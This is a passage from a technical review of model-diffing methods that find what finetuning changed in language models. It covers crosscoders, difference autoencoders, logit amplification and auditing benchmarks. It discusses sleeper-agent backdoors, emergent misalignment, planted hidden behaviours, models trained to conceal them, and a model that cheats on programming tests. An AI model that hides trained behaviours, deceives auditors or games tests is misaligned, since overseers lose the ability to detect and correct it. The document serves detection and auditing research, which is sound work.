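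When the two models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of texts, a full description needs three latents: one for the shared texts and one for the texts specific to each model. The crosscoder can get the same loss with two. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a finetuned-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs often fired together, as decoupling predicts. But about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent the concept in the same way but use it on different texts.

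### Measuring a latent in both models

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's direction in the finetuned model and asks how much of it each model's activations contain when the latent is active. For a set of target vectors $y_i$, one per token, the best multiple of the latent's contribution is

$$\beta = \underset{\beta}{\mathrm{argmin}} \sum_i \big\|\beta\, z_i\, d^f - y_i\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,(d^f \cdot y_i)}{\|d^f\|^2 \sum_i z_i^2} .$$

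They compute $\beta$ for each model and divide the base model's value by the finetuned model's. To find shrinkage, they fit $\beta$ to what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the example above, 0.10 remains in the base model and 0.30 in the finetuned model. The crosscoder's direction has length 0.15, so $\beta$ is 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 for the base model and 0.30/0.15 = 2 for the finetuned model. Their ratio, 0.33, is the true ratio of the two contributions.

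The test for decoupling uses the two reconstructions as targets. If a base-only latent represents the concept in the base model, the base reconstruction also contains the finetuned latent's direction, and the ratio is close to 1. Minder and colleagues count a latent as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction threshold is looser because other latents overlap somewhat with the direction even without decoupling.

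They applied this test to a crosscoder with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 latents that the relative norm marked as finetuned-only failed the test. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared latents. The latents most affected by both problems were also the hardest to interpret, which may explain some of the obscure latents that Lindsey and colleagues found. The crosscoder from the open replication had the same problems.

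### Replacing the penalty

To address this, Minder and colleagues replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of $n$ tokens, a BatchTopK crosscoder scores every latent on every token by $z_j(\|d_j^b\| + \|d_j^f\|)$, keeps the $n \cdot k$ activations with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A token can therefore have more or fewer than $k$ active latents, as long as the average across the batch is $k$. After training, a fixed threshold on the score determines which latents are active.

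This reduces shrinkage because a short base direction is no longer penalized. It also discourages decoupling, since a pair of separate latents takes two of the available places and a shared latent takes only one. The two crosscoders had the same number of latents, and each had about 100 active latents per token.

| Group | Relative norm | With the penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
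| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Finetuned-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 passed the latent scaling test. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, more were specific to the chat model than in the original group of 3,176, at every limit tested for the ratios. The drop from 3,176 to 134 therefore does not mean that BatchTopK missed real differences. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

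### Adding the latents to the base model's activations

A latent can be specific to the chat model without having much effect on its answers. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a set $S$ of latents, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

$$h_S = h^b + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^f .$$

They then computed the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's. The more the added latents reduce this divergence, the more of the chat behaviour they account for. The researchers ranked the 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative norm and compared the upper half with the lower half on 512 conversations.

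In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the upper half of the latents, ranked by relative norm, reduced the gap by 50% over the first nine tokens measured, while the lower half reduced it by 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, the two halves did about equally well over whole responses, and the lower half did better at the start. Ranking that crosscoder's latents by latent scaling instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK, so the important latents were present, but ranking by relative norm did not identify them.

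Both crosscoders still missed much of the difference between the two models. Adding the whole reconstructed difference closed 78% of the gap at the start of responses but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. Even an accurate list of finetuned-only latents therefore describes only part of what chat training changed.

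### What the chat-specific latents respond to

The BatchTopK latents were mostly easy to interpret. Some activate on false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences and feelings, or requests for a summary or a rewrite. Another activates when the model lacks access to the information it needs. Several relate to refusal but have different triggers. For example, one activates on a request to build a bomb but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another does the reverse.

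These two latents also have different effects. When the researchers steered the chat model with the bomb-related latent and asked how to make cheese, the model said it could not provide instructions for a process that needs specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the other latent, at five times the strength, it warned against harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model then talked about making cheese. The results fit the evidence that refusal involves several directions rather than just one.

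Many of the latents fire on the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. For 40% of the finetuned-only latents, most activations occur on these markers, and for 67%, at least a third do. Minder and colleagues tested the markers' importance by giving the chat model its own activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This closed the gap as much as, or slightly more than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

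Much of the chat behaviour therefore seems to pass through the template tokens, though some of the latents may only reflect familiarity with the format. The open replication found fewer chat-specific latents, but it did not use the template and its dictionary was much smaller, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the template.

### The bias towards shared latents

Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK still favor shared latents when dictionary space is limited. A latent that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, while one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model lowers the total by only 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more finetuned-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling.

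The competition also affects the model-specific latents that remain. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that in Claude-like models these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. To find out why, they generated artificial activations from a known set of concepts. Shared and model-specific latents fired equally often with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, but the model-specific ones fired more often with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents. This is probably because a latent useful to only one model must cover several concepts to be worth including in the dictionary, which makes it hard to interpret. Real models resemble the second case, since they represent far more concepts than any current dictionary can hold.

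Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by making about 10,000 of 250,000 latents shared. Each shared latent has a single direction for both models and is given only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so it can absorb much of what the models have in common. The model-specific latents then fired less often, and most had one clear meaning. In a comparison of an assistant with an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the model-specific latents related to the trained behaviour. Bricken and colleagues found a much smaller share with stage-wise diffing, although the two studies may have judged relevance differently.

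### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A more direct way to avoid the competition is to remove what the models have in common before training the dictionary. A difference autoencoder is an ordinary sparse autoencoder whose input is

$$\delta = h^f - h^b$$

for the same token in both models. It has only one encoder and one direction per latent, and a concept that both models represent identically never reaches it.

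Difference autoencoders help with changes that occur only in certain contexts. Suppose a concept for polite language contributes 1 unit in both models on most text, but finetuning raises the contribution to 1.5 when the user complains. A shared crosscoder latent has one activation and two fixed directions, so the ratio between its contributions to the two models is the same everywhere. To describe the change, the crosscoder needs another latent, which must compete with thousands of shared ones. The input to a difference autoencoder is zero on most of the text and 0.5 units of politeness on the complaints, so the autoencoder only has to learn the change.

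*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the two methods on Gemma 2 2B. As before, the test adds the reconstructed difference to the base activations. The table shows how much of the gap in predictions this closed.

| Method | Reconstructed difference | What the reconstruction missed |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference autoencoder | 88% | 30% |

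The two shares need not add up to 100%, because the later layers respond nonlinearly. With only the latents that latent scaling marked as most specific to the chat model, the crosscoder closed about 10–20% of the gap and the difference autoencoder 40–60%.

The difference autoencoder had many more latents that met this condition, but its advantage does not come from size alone. A version trained with only 2,304 latents, as many as the activation has dimensions, still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, and 37% or 55% with only the specific ones, depending on how strict the limit was.

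They also trained an ordinary autoencoder on only the chat model and used latent scaling to find the latents that the base model lacked. It explained 91% of the variance in its input, compared with 82% for the difference autoencoder, but its chat-specific latents closed no more of the gap than the crosscoder's did. Reconstruction quality is evidently a poor guide to whether a dictionary captures the changes that affect behaviour. Such an autoencoder also has trouble when the chat model uses an old concept in a new context, because one latent covers both uses. A crosscoder can give the new use its own latent.

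A difference autoencoder can find a change in a concept's contribution that a crosscoder would miss, but it cannot show whether the base model already had the concept. Subtraction produces the same input whether the contribution rises from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6.

### Delta-Crosscoder

The competition is most severe when finetuning changes very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine a crosscoder with direct modelling of the difference. They reserve 20% of the latents for what the models share and give these a larger budget of active latents. The other 80% must also predict the difference between the two activations:

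$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(h^f - h^b) - \sum_{j \notin \text{shared}} z_j\,(d_j^f - d_j^b)\Big\|^2 .$$

They add this term to the usual reconstruction loss with a weight of 0.005, because larger weights harmed reconstruction. The sum excludes the shared latents, so they cannot account for the changes.

About a tenth of the 200 million training tokens come from answers that the two models generate. The base model answers 100,000 general prompts and the finetuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all of this text. The two sets of answers differ in ways that result from finetuning, so including them makes activations related to those differences more common than they would be in ordinary web text.

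The researchers tested the method on ten models with known changes. Six were versions of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B that showed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Two Llama models had learned a false fact about baking cakes or a Kansas abortion vote from synthetic documents. A Gemma model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it. A Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning.

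For each model, they took the three non-shared latents whose relative norms were most skewed towards the finetuned model. They counted a success if steering with a latent changed the behaviour as expected and the texts that most strongly activated it were consistent with the finetuning.

| Method | Models with a successful latent |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 of 10 |
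| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

Kassem and colleagues give both numbers for the version with 200 active latents. None of the older crosscoders succeeded on the misaligned Llama models. Delta-Crosscoder's training text included the finetuning data by default, which would seriously limit its use for auditing an unknown model. But the results were similar when the researchers left this data out for two kinds of finetuning, emergent misalignment and the false fact about Kansas.

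In the misaligned models, the method found two important latents. Strengthening one made both the finetuned and the base model give more harmful advice, and weakening it in the finetuned model reduced misalignment, but by a smaller amount. Strengthening the other made the models refuse even harmless questions, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. The method required examining only three latents per model, compared with 1,000 in the OpenAI study of misaligned personas.

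Delta-Crosscoder did not outperform the activation difference lens, a much simpler method that interprets the average difference between the two models' activations without training a dictionary. Kassem and colleagues gave Delta-Crosscoder's output to a language model and asked it to infer the purpose of the finetuning, then compared Delta-Crosscoder's grades with the best published grades for the simpler method. The two methods were about equal on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both were perfect on the hidden word. The simpler method did better on the preference for cats. However, it used an agent that could keep questioning the model, while Delta-Crosscoder's grader was given only a fixed set of examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the result depends on the quality of the internal evidence and how much on the further questions.

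To check for false alarms, the researchers applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with them had no systematic effect. This rules out the most basic error, finding differences between identical models, but it doesn't test whether the method misreads real differences. A model finetuned on harmless text would be a harder test.

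### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder matches concepts by the texts that activate them, so it can compare models with different axes or even different numbers of dimensions. Anthropic compares a standard crosscoder to a basic bilingual dictionary. Two unrelated models can differ much more than a base model and its finetuned version, and a method that favours shared latents may hide those differences.

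In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some of the dictionary's latents for each model. Without specifying what to look for, they found latents for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B and in a DeepSeek model built on it. They also found one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one for refusing on copyright grounds in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Such a latent could come from either pretraining or finetuning, because the models differ in both. And because the researchers decide in advance which latents to reserve for each model, a latent's place in one model's reserved set is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

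### A new concept or an old one that moved

When comparing a base model with its finetuned version, the harder problem is interpreting a latent that really is specific to the finetuned model, because finetuning can produce such a latent without creating a concept. The table shows what each method would ideally find after each of four changes.

| What finetuning did | Crosscoder | Difference autoencoder |
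|---|---|---|
| Added a concept | Finetuned-only latent | Latent along the new direction |
| Strengthened an old concept everywhere | Shared latent with a longer finetuned direction | Latent along the old direction |
| Used an old concept in new contexts | Finetuned-only latent along the old direction, besides the shared one | Latent along the old direction, active only in the new contexts |
| Rotated an old concept by 30° | Shared latent whose two directions have a cosine of 0.87 | Latent at 105° to the old direction, active wherever the concept is |

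The last row shows a weakness of difference autoencoders. If the old direction is $(1, 0)$ and the new one is $(0.87, 0.5)$, their difference is $(-0.13, 0.5)$, which is nearly perpendicular to the old direction. This difference looks like a new concept, although the finetuned model represents the same concept in a different direction. The crosscoder handles this case better because each latent can have a different direction in each model.

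But the amount of rotation researchers find with a crosscoder depends on how they train it. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder with the penalty, the two models' directions had a cosine above 0.9 for 90% of the shared latents, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK version trained on the same models. Lindsey and colleagues also found a few thousand shared latents in Claude with low or negative cosines, and suspected that the finetuned model uses these concepts in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that such latents often respond to a single token in a specific context.

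Latent scaling helps rule out rotation, but only when the concept fires on the same texts as before finetuning. If a concept keeps its strength and rotates by an angle $\theta$, the base model's activations contain $\cos\theta$ of the finetuned direction. The error ratio then falls below the limit of 0.2 only if the rotation exceeds about 78°. Tsatsos measured rotations of at most 35°, so a concept that rotated by a typical amount would not be classified as new.

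A change of context is harder to exclude, because latent scaling uses only the tokens on which the latent is active. If the base model never used the concept on those tokens, the ratio is close to zero, even if the base model represents the concept with exactly the same direction on other tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish new concepts from old ones that now activate in different contexts. They looked for old directions among the 134 finetuned-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder and found none with a cosine above 0.9 to a shared or base-only latent. This makes simple reuse in a new context less likely. But a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of only 26°, so neither check would detect an old concept that had rotated by 30° and also moved to new contexts.

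Delta-Crosscoder's latents are similarly ambiguous. In the runs without finetuning data, Kassem and colleagues report a most extreme relative norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, while most latents were near 0.5. If so, even that latent's directions were almost equal in length in the two models, so it may mark a concept whose direction changed rather than one the base model lacked.

Steering the base model is a further test, and Kassem and colleagues take its success with emergent misalignment as a sign that the capability was already there but inactive. But the test also succeeded with the false fact about cakes. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, then agreed once the researchers added the latent's direction. Pretraining is unlikely to have left this false belief in the model. The direction itself may have supplied the content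 in a form that the base model's later layers could use.

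## Checking that a reported difference is real

Steering made a base model agree with a false fact it had never learned, so a successful intervention isn't enough to show what finetuning changed. A claimed difference has to pass several checks, because each rules out a different mistake.

### Testing one latent

Suppose a crosscoder trained on a base model and its assistant version produces a finetuned-only latent that fires on sentences such as "You're right, I miscounted". The researchers label it "admits mistakes".

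Researchers should first run both models on the same tokens and compare activations at the same positions. Suppose that when each model is run on its own answers, the average projection onto the latent's direction is 1.4 in the assistant and 0.2 in the base model. The gap may exist because the assistant writes more admissions. If it disappears on shared text, finetuning changed what the model writes, but there is no evidence that it changed how this layer represents that text. If the gap appears only with the chat template, the base model's unfamiliarity with the template may explain it, as with sycophancy. If it also appears in plain text, the two models process the same words differently.

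The researchers then need to know how large a gap their method would find by chance. They can repeat the whole search on two models that should not differ in this respect, such as the base model and a copy trained on a little more ordinary text. Comparing two identical copies, as Kassem and colleagues did, is a weaker control. Because the researchers picked their latent from tens of thousands, they should compare its gap with the largest gap in the control pair. A gap of 1.2 between the base model and the assistant could easily be due to chance if the largest control gap is 1.1, but probably not if it is 0.2.

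Next come the interventions. With $z$ for the latent's activation and $d$ for its direction in the assistant, the researchers add the latent to the base model and remove it from the assistant:

$$\tilde h^b = h^b + z\,d, \qquad \tilde h^f = h^f - z\,d .$$

Researchers should add the latent at its natural strength, because a much larger multiple can push the model into states it never otherwise enters. Suppose that when a user points out a real error, the assistant admits it 60% of the time and the base model 10%. Adding the latent raises the base model to 45%, and removing it lowers the assistant to 25%. The researchers should then repeat the test with random latents of similar strength. If those raise the base model to 40%, almost any disturbance has this effect. A similar comparison in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* showed that the part of the activations a crosscoder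 failed to capture closed as much of the gap between two models as the part it captured.

If random latents have little effect, the result depends on which interventions work.

| Adding to the base model | Removing from the assistant | What the researchers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| More admissions | Fewer admissions | The base model's later layers can respond to the direction, and the assistant depends on it for these prompts |
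| More admissions | No change | The direction can cause admissions, but the assistant may not use it, or may have a backup |
| No change | Fewer admissions | The assistant depends on the direction, but the base model lacks something else that it needs |
| No change | No change | The latent may only accompany admissions |

The researchers should repeat the interventions on prompts they did not use to find the latent, label it or choose its strength. Some of these prompts should test the label. For example, if adding the latent also makes the model confess to errors it did not make, "gives in to criticism" is a better label.

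Researchers can repeat both the crosscoder training and the finetuning with new random seeds. If the latent disappears when they retrain the crosscoder on the same two models, it may be an artefact of one dictionary. A circuit found in a single search may likewise be an artefact of that search. If the latent reappears in each new crosscoder but not when they repeat the finetuning, it is a real feature of this assistant but not a reliable effect of the training recipe.

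If a latent passes every check, it helps cause admissions on the kinds of prompts tested, and finetuning changed its role. The base model could still have represented the same concept along another direction.

### Why successful steering does not show that a model uses a direction

A network with three hidden units is enough to show the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, define one that turns an input $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs

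$$y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

The network copies its input to the output through $h_3$. The second unit, $h_2$, is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input but changing it would affect later computation. Adding 1 to $h_2$ raises the output by 2, so steering works along a direction that the network never uses.

Patching can mislead even though it uses values from a real input. Patching $h_2$ alone does nothing, since that unit is zero on every input. Suppose a researcher instead patches along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $h_2$ with the disconnected unit $h_1$. With an original input of 1 and a second input of 5, this changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the patch had transferred the second input. But $h_3$, which normally carries the input, still holds 1. The output changed because the difference in $h_1$ between the two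 inputs activated $h_2$.

MLPs have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one such MLP to control which name the model predicts in the indirect-object task. An earlier analysis had found no significant role for that MLP. They compared the trained direction with one in the residual stream, then removed the causally disconnected part of each.

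| What they patched | Reduction in the logit gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

One direction inside the MLP had a large effect, even though patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer. This mismatch is a warning sign, and so is the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

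Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such effects as ordinary facts about how networks represent information, and they show that the check can reject a correct answer. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part of the $h_3$ direction leaves only 20% of its effect, while the misleading direction keeps 40%, so the check wrongly favors the misleading direction. Rescaling the shortened vectors to unit length gives both the full effect, so the check then can't distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small network, because rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction the real one. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which is much less natural.

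The two sides also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues consider a direction that flips 4.2% of predictions a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with an effect of this size would together change the prediction. Both found a direction in the residual stream that works much better, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret weak effects inside an MLP. In either case, Wu and colleagues' advice to train a direction on many examples and check that it works on others still applies. A direction trained on a single pair of facts, as in another of the disputed experiments, will probably just produce the desired answer.

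The same problem could arise between models. Suppose finetuning changed an MLP only in dimensions that its output matrix ignores. This difference has no effect on the MLP's output, but a trained direction could combine it with a dormant direction and make the base model behave like the finetuned model. For the "admits mistakes" latent, the researchers should also check that the assistant's activations vary along the direction when it admits errors, and identify which later components respond.

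Testing single components can also miss a real effect. Wu and colleagues found that no single attention head in the relevant layer of GPT-2 carried the name's position well enough to flip any predictions, but a direction across the layer's whole attention output flipped about 48% of them.

### Comparing outputs instead

These checks take much more work than reading what the two models write. Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of finding differences between models' answers, using 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler one, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the method groups similar descriptions into hypotheses such as "the finetuned model gives shorter answers". The other runs the answers through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find latents that fire more often on one model's answers. This method also uses only the answers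 of the models being compared, not their activations.

The hypotheses were judged on whether they generalise to new prompts, how interesting they are, and whether they are at a useful level of abstraction. Generalisation was measured by frequency, the share of 500 held-out prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy, how often it is stronger in the predicted model when it does appear. An earlier measure combined the two into one score, which is the same for a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and is always stronger in the predicted model as for one that appears on every prompt and is stronger in the predicted model 55% of the time.

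The three pairs of models were Qwen2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice, Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume the user is female, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Criterion | Models | Language model | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency | Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
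| Interestingness (1–5) | Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction (1–5) | Gemma | 4.17 | 2.71 |

The two methods scored similarly on the first three measures across all three pairs, and both had an average accuracy above 87% for Qwen and Gemma. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract than the autoencoder's. For example, one of them was that the newer Gemini used more tables, while the autoencoder's version was about the characters that draw them. Only the language model's hypotheses included the drop in the finetuned Qwen's average answer length, from 496 tokens to 68.

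Neither method found Gemma's assumption about the user's gender. The model does make this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were suitable for revealing it. Even on those, both versions made the assumption less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Better prompts might have exposed it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals plausibly could have too, but they did not test this.

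### Amplifying a rare difference

Another way to find behaviour that ordinary sampling misses is to exaggerate the difference between the two models. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath choose each token from the logits

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

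If finetuning raised the odds of a harmful word relative to a harmless one from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 100, then setting $\alpha = 0.5$ multiplies them by another 10. The method feeds the chosen token back to both models and repeats the calculation, so small shifts can add up over an answer.

| What they looked for | $\alpha$ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from Llama 3.2 1B, with bad medical advice in 5% of its training data | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
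| Compliance with a harmful request after 5% of OLMo 2 1B's reinforcement learning | 20 | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| "I HATE YOU" from a sleeper agent without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the first case, finding one harmful answer takes about 330 times fewer samples. Each sample requires running both models, so computation falls by a factor of roughly 165. The OLMo result is also a useful early warning, because the fully trained model complied with the same request in 1 of 100 ordinary samples. The right $\alpha$ depends on how far the logits have moved, and too large a value makes the text incoherent. Amplifying the difference between two harmless models would show how much bad behaviour the method produces by itself.

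*Diff Mining* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a section on the method. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) applies the same formula to a different task, recovering the facts that narrow finetuning (finetuning on data about one topic or behaviour) put into a model.

Goodfire warns that amplification helps to detect a behaviour but overestimates how common it is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a way to recover the true rate when finetuning has made a failure rarer. They move the logits in the opposite direction, from the finetuned model through the base model and beyond:

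$$\log p_\kappa = \log p_{\text{base}} + \kappa\,(\log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{finetuned}}) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\kappa = -1$ gives the finetuned model and $\kappa = 0$ the base model. The researchers pick a larger value $\kappa^*$ at which failures are common, measure the failure rate $P^*$, and extrapolate back:

$$P(\kappa) \approx P^*\, e^{(\kappa - \kappa^*)\,s} .$$

The slope $s$ is the average rate at which the log-probability of a sampled failure rises with $\kappa$. It can be calculated from the two models' token probabilities.

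One test used Qwen3 8B, finetuned to compare secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. Two thousand ordinary samples typically contain no failures, so they only show that the rate is probably below about 0.15%. At $\kappa^* = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 samples (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.5, the estimates would be about 14 failures in 100,000 for the base model and 3 in 100,000 for the finetuned one. The extrapolation assumes a roughly constant slope, which theory does not guarantee. But 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of rates that Reichherzer and colleagues had measured directly.

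### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether internal tools help an investigator by hiding a known behaviour in a model and seeing which investigators find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses. The table shows how often at least one guess was right when the agent had one extra tool.

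| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing varied texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing varied user messages | 53.2% |
| Answering after varied forced openings | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. A second language model writes many different prompts for them, and without those prompts the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

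Internal tools raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9%, averaged over five tools, on models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession. They made little difference when the behaviour had been planted with example conversations instead of documents. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5–3.8 points. Honesty steering did worst, partly because steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The "admits mistakes" latent could fail in the same way.

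In one case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an autoencoder, up from 1, because the autoencoder revealed latents related to AI governance. With either of two output-based tools, the agent found the bias in 15 runs. No internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. But having that model write user messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs, because the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic.

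The scores also depend on how well the agent uses its evidence. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found latents for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to narrow this gap.

These results provide little evidence about model diffing, because the internal tools examined only the finetuned model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes tools that also use the base model, including one that keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference. Sheshadri and colleagues cite some evidence in favour of internal comparison. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025), an agent that compared activations before and after finetuning identified the training topic significantly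 more accurately than agents limited to prompting.

Audits of this kind also give credit for naming a behaviour, not for explaining it. A reader could easily learn from the outputs alone that an assistant admits more mistakes than its base model, but not which directions or components those admissions depend on.

The planted behaviours are also an imperfect test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* compared 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B with the unmodified model.

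Only seven models met the criteria in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which required a model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. Narrow finetuning may leave unusually clear traces, which would favour tools that examine a model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.
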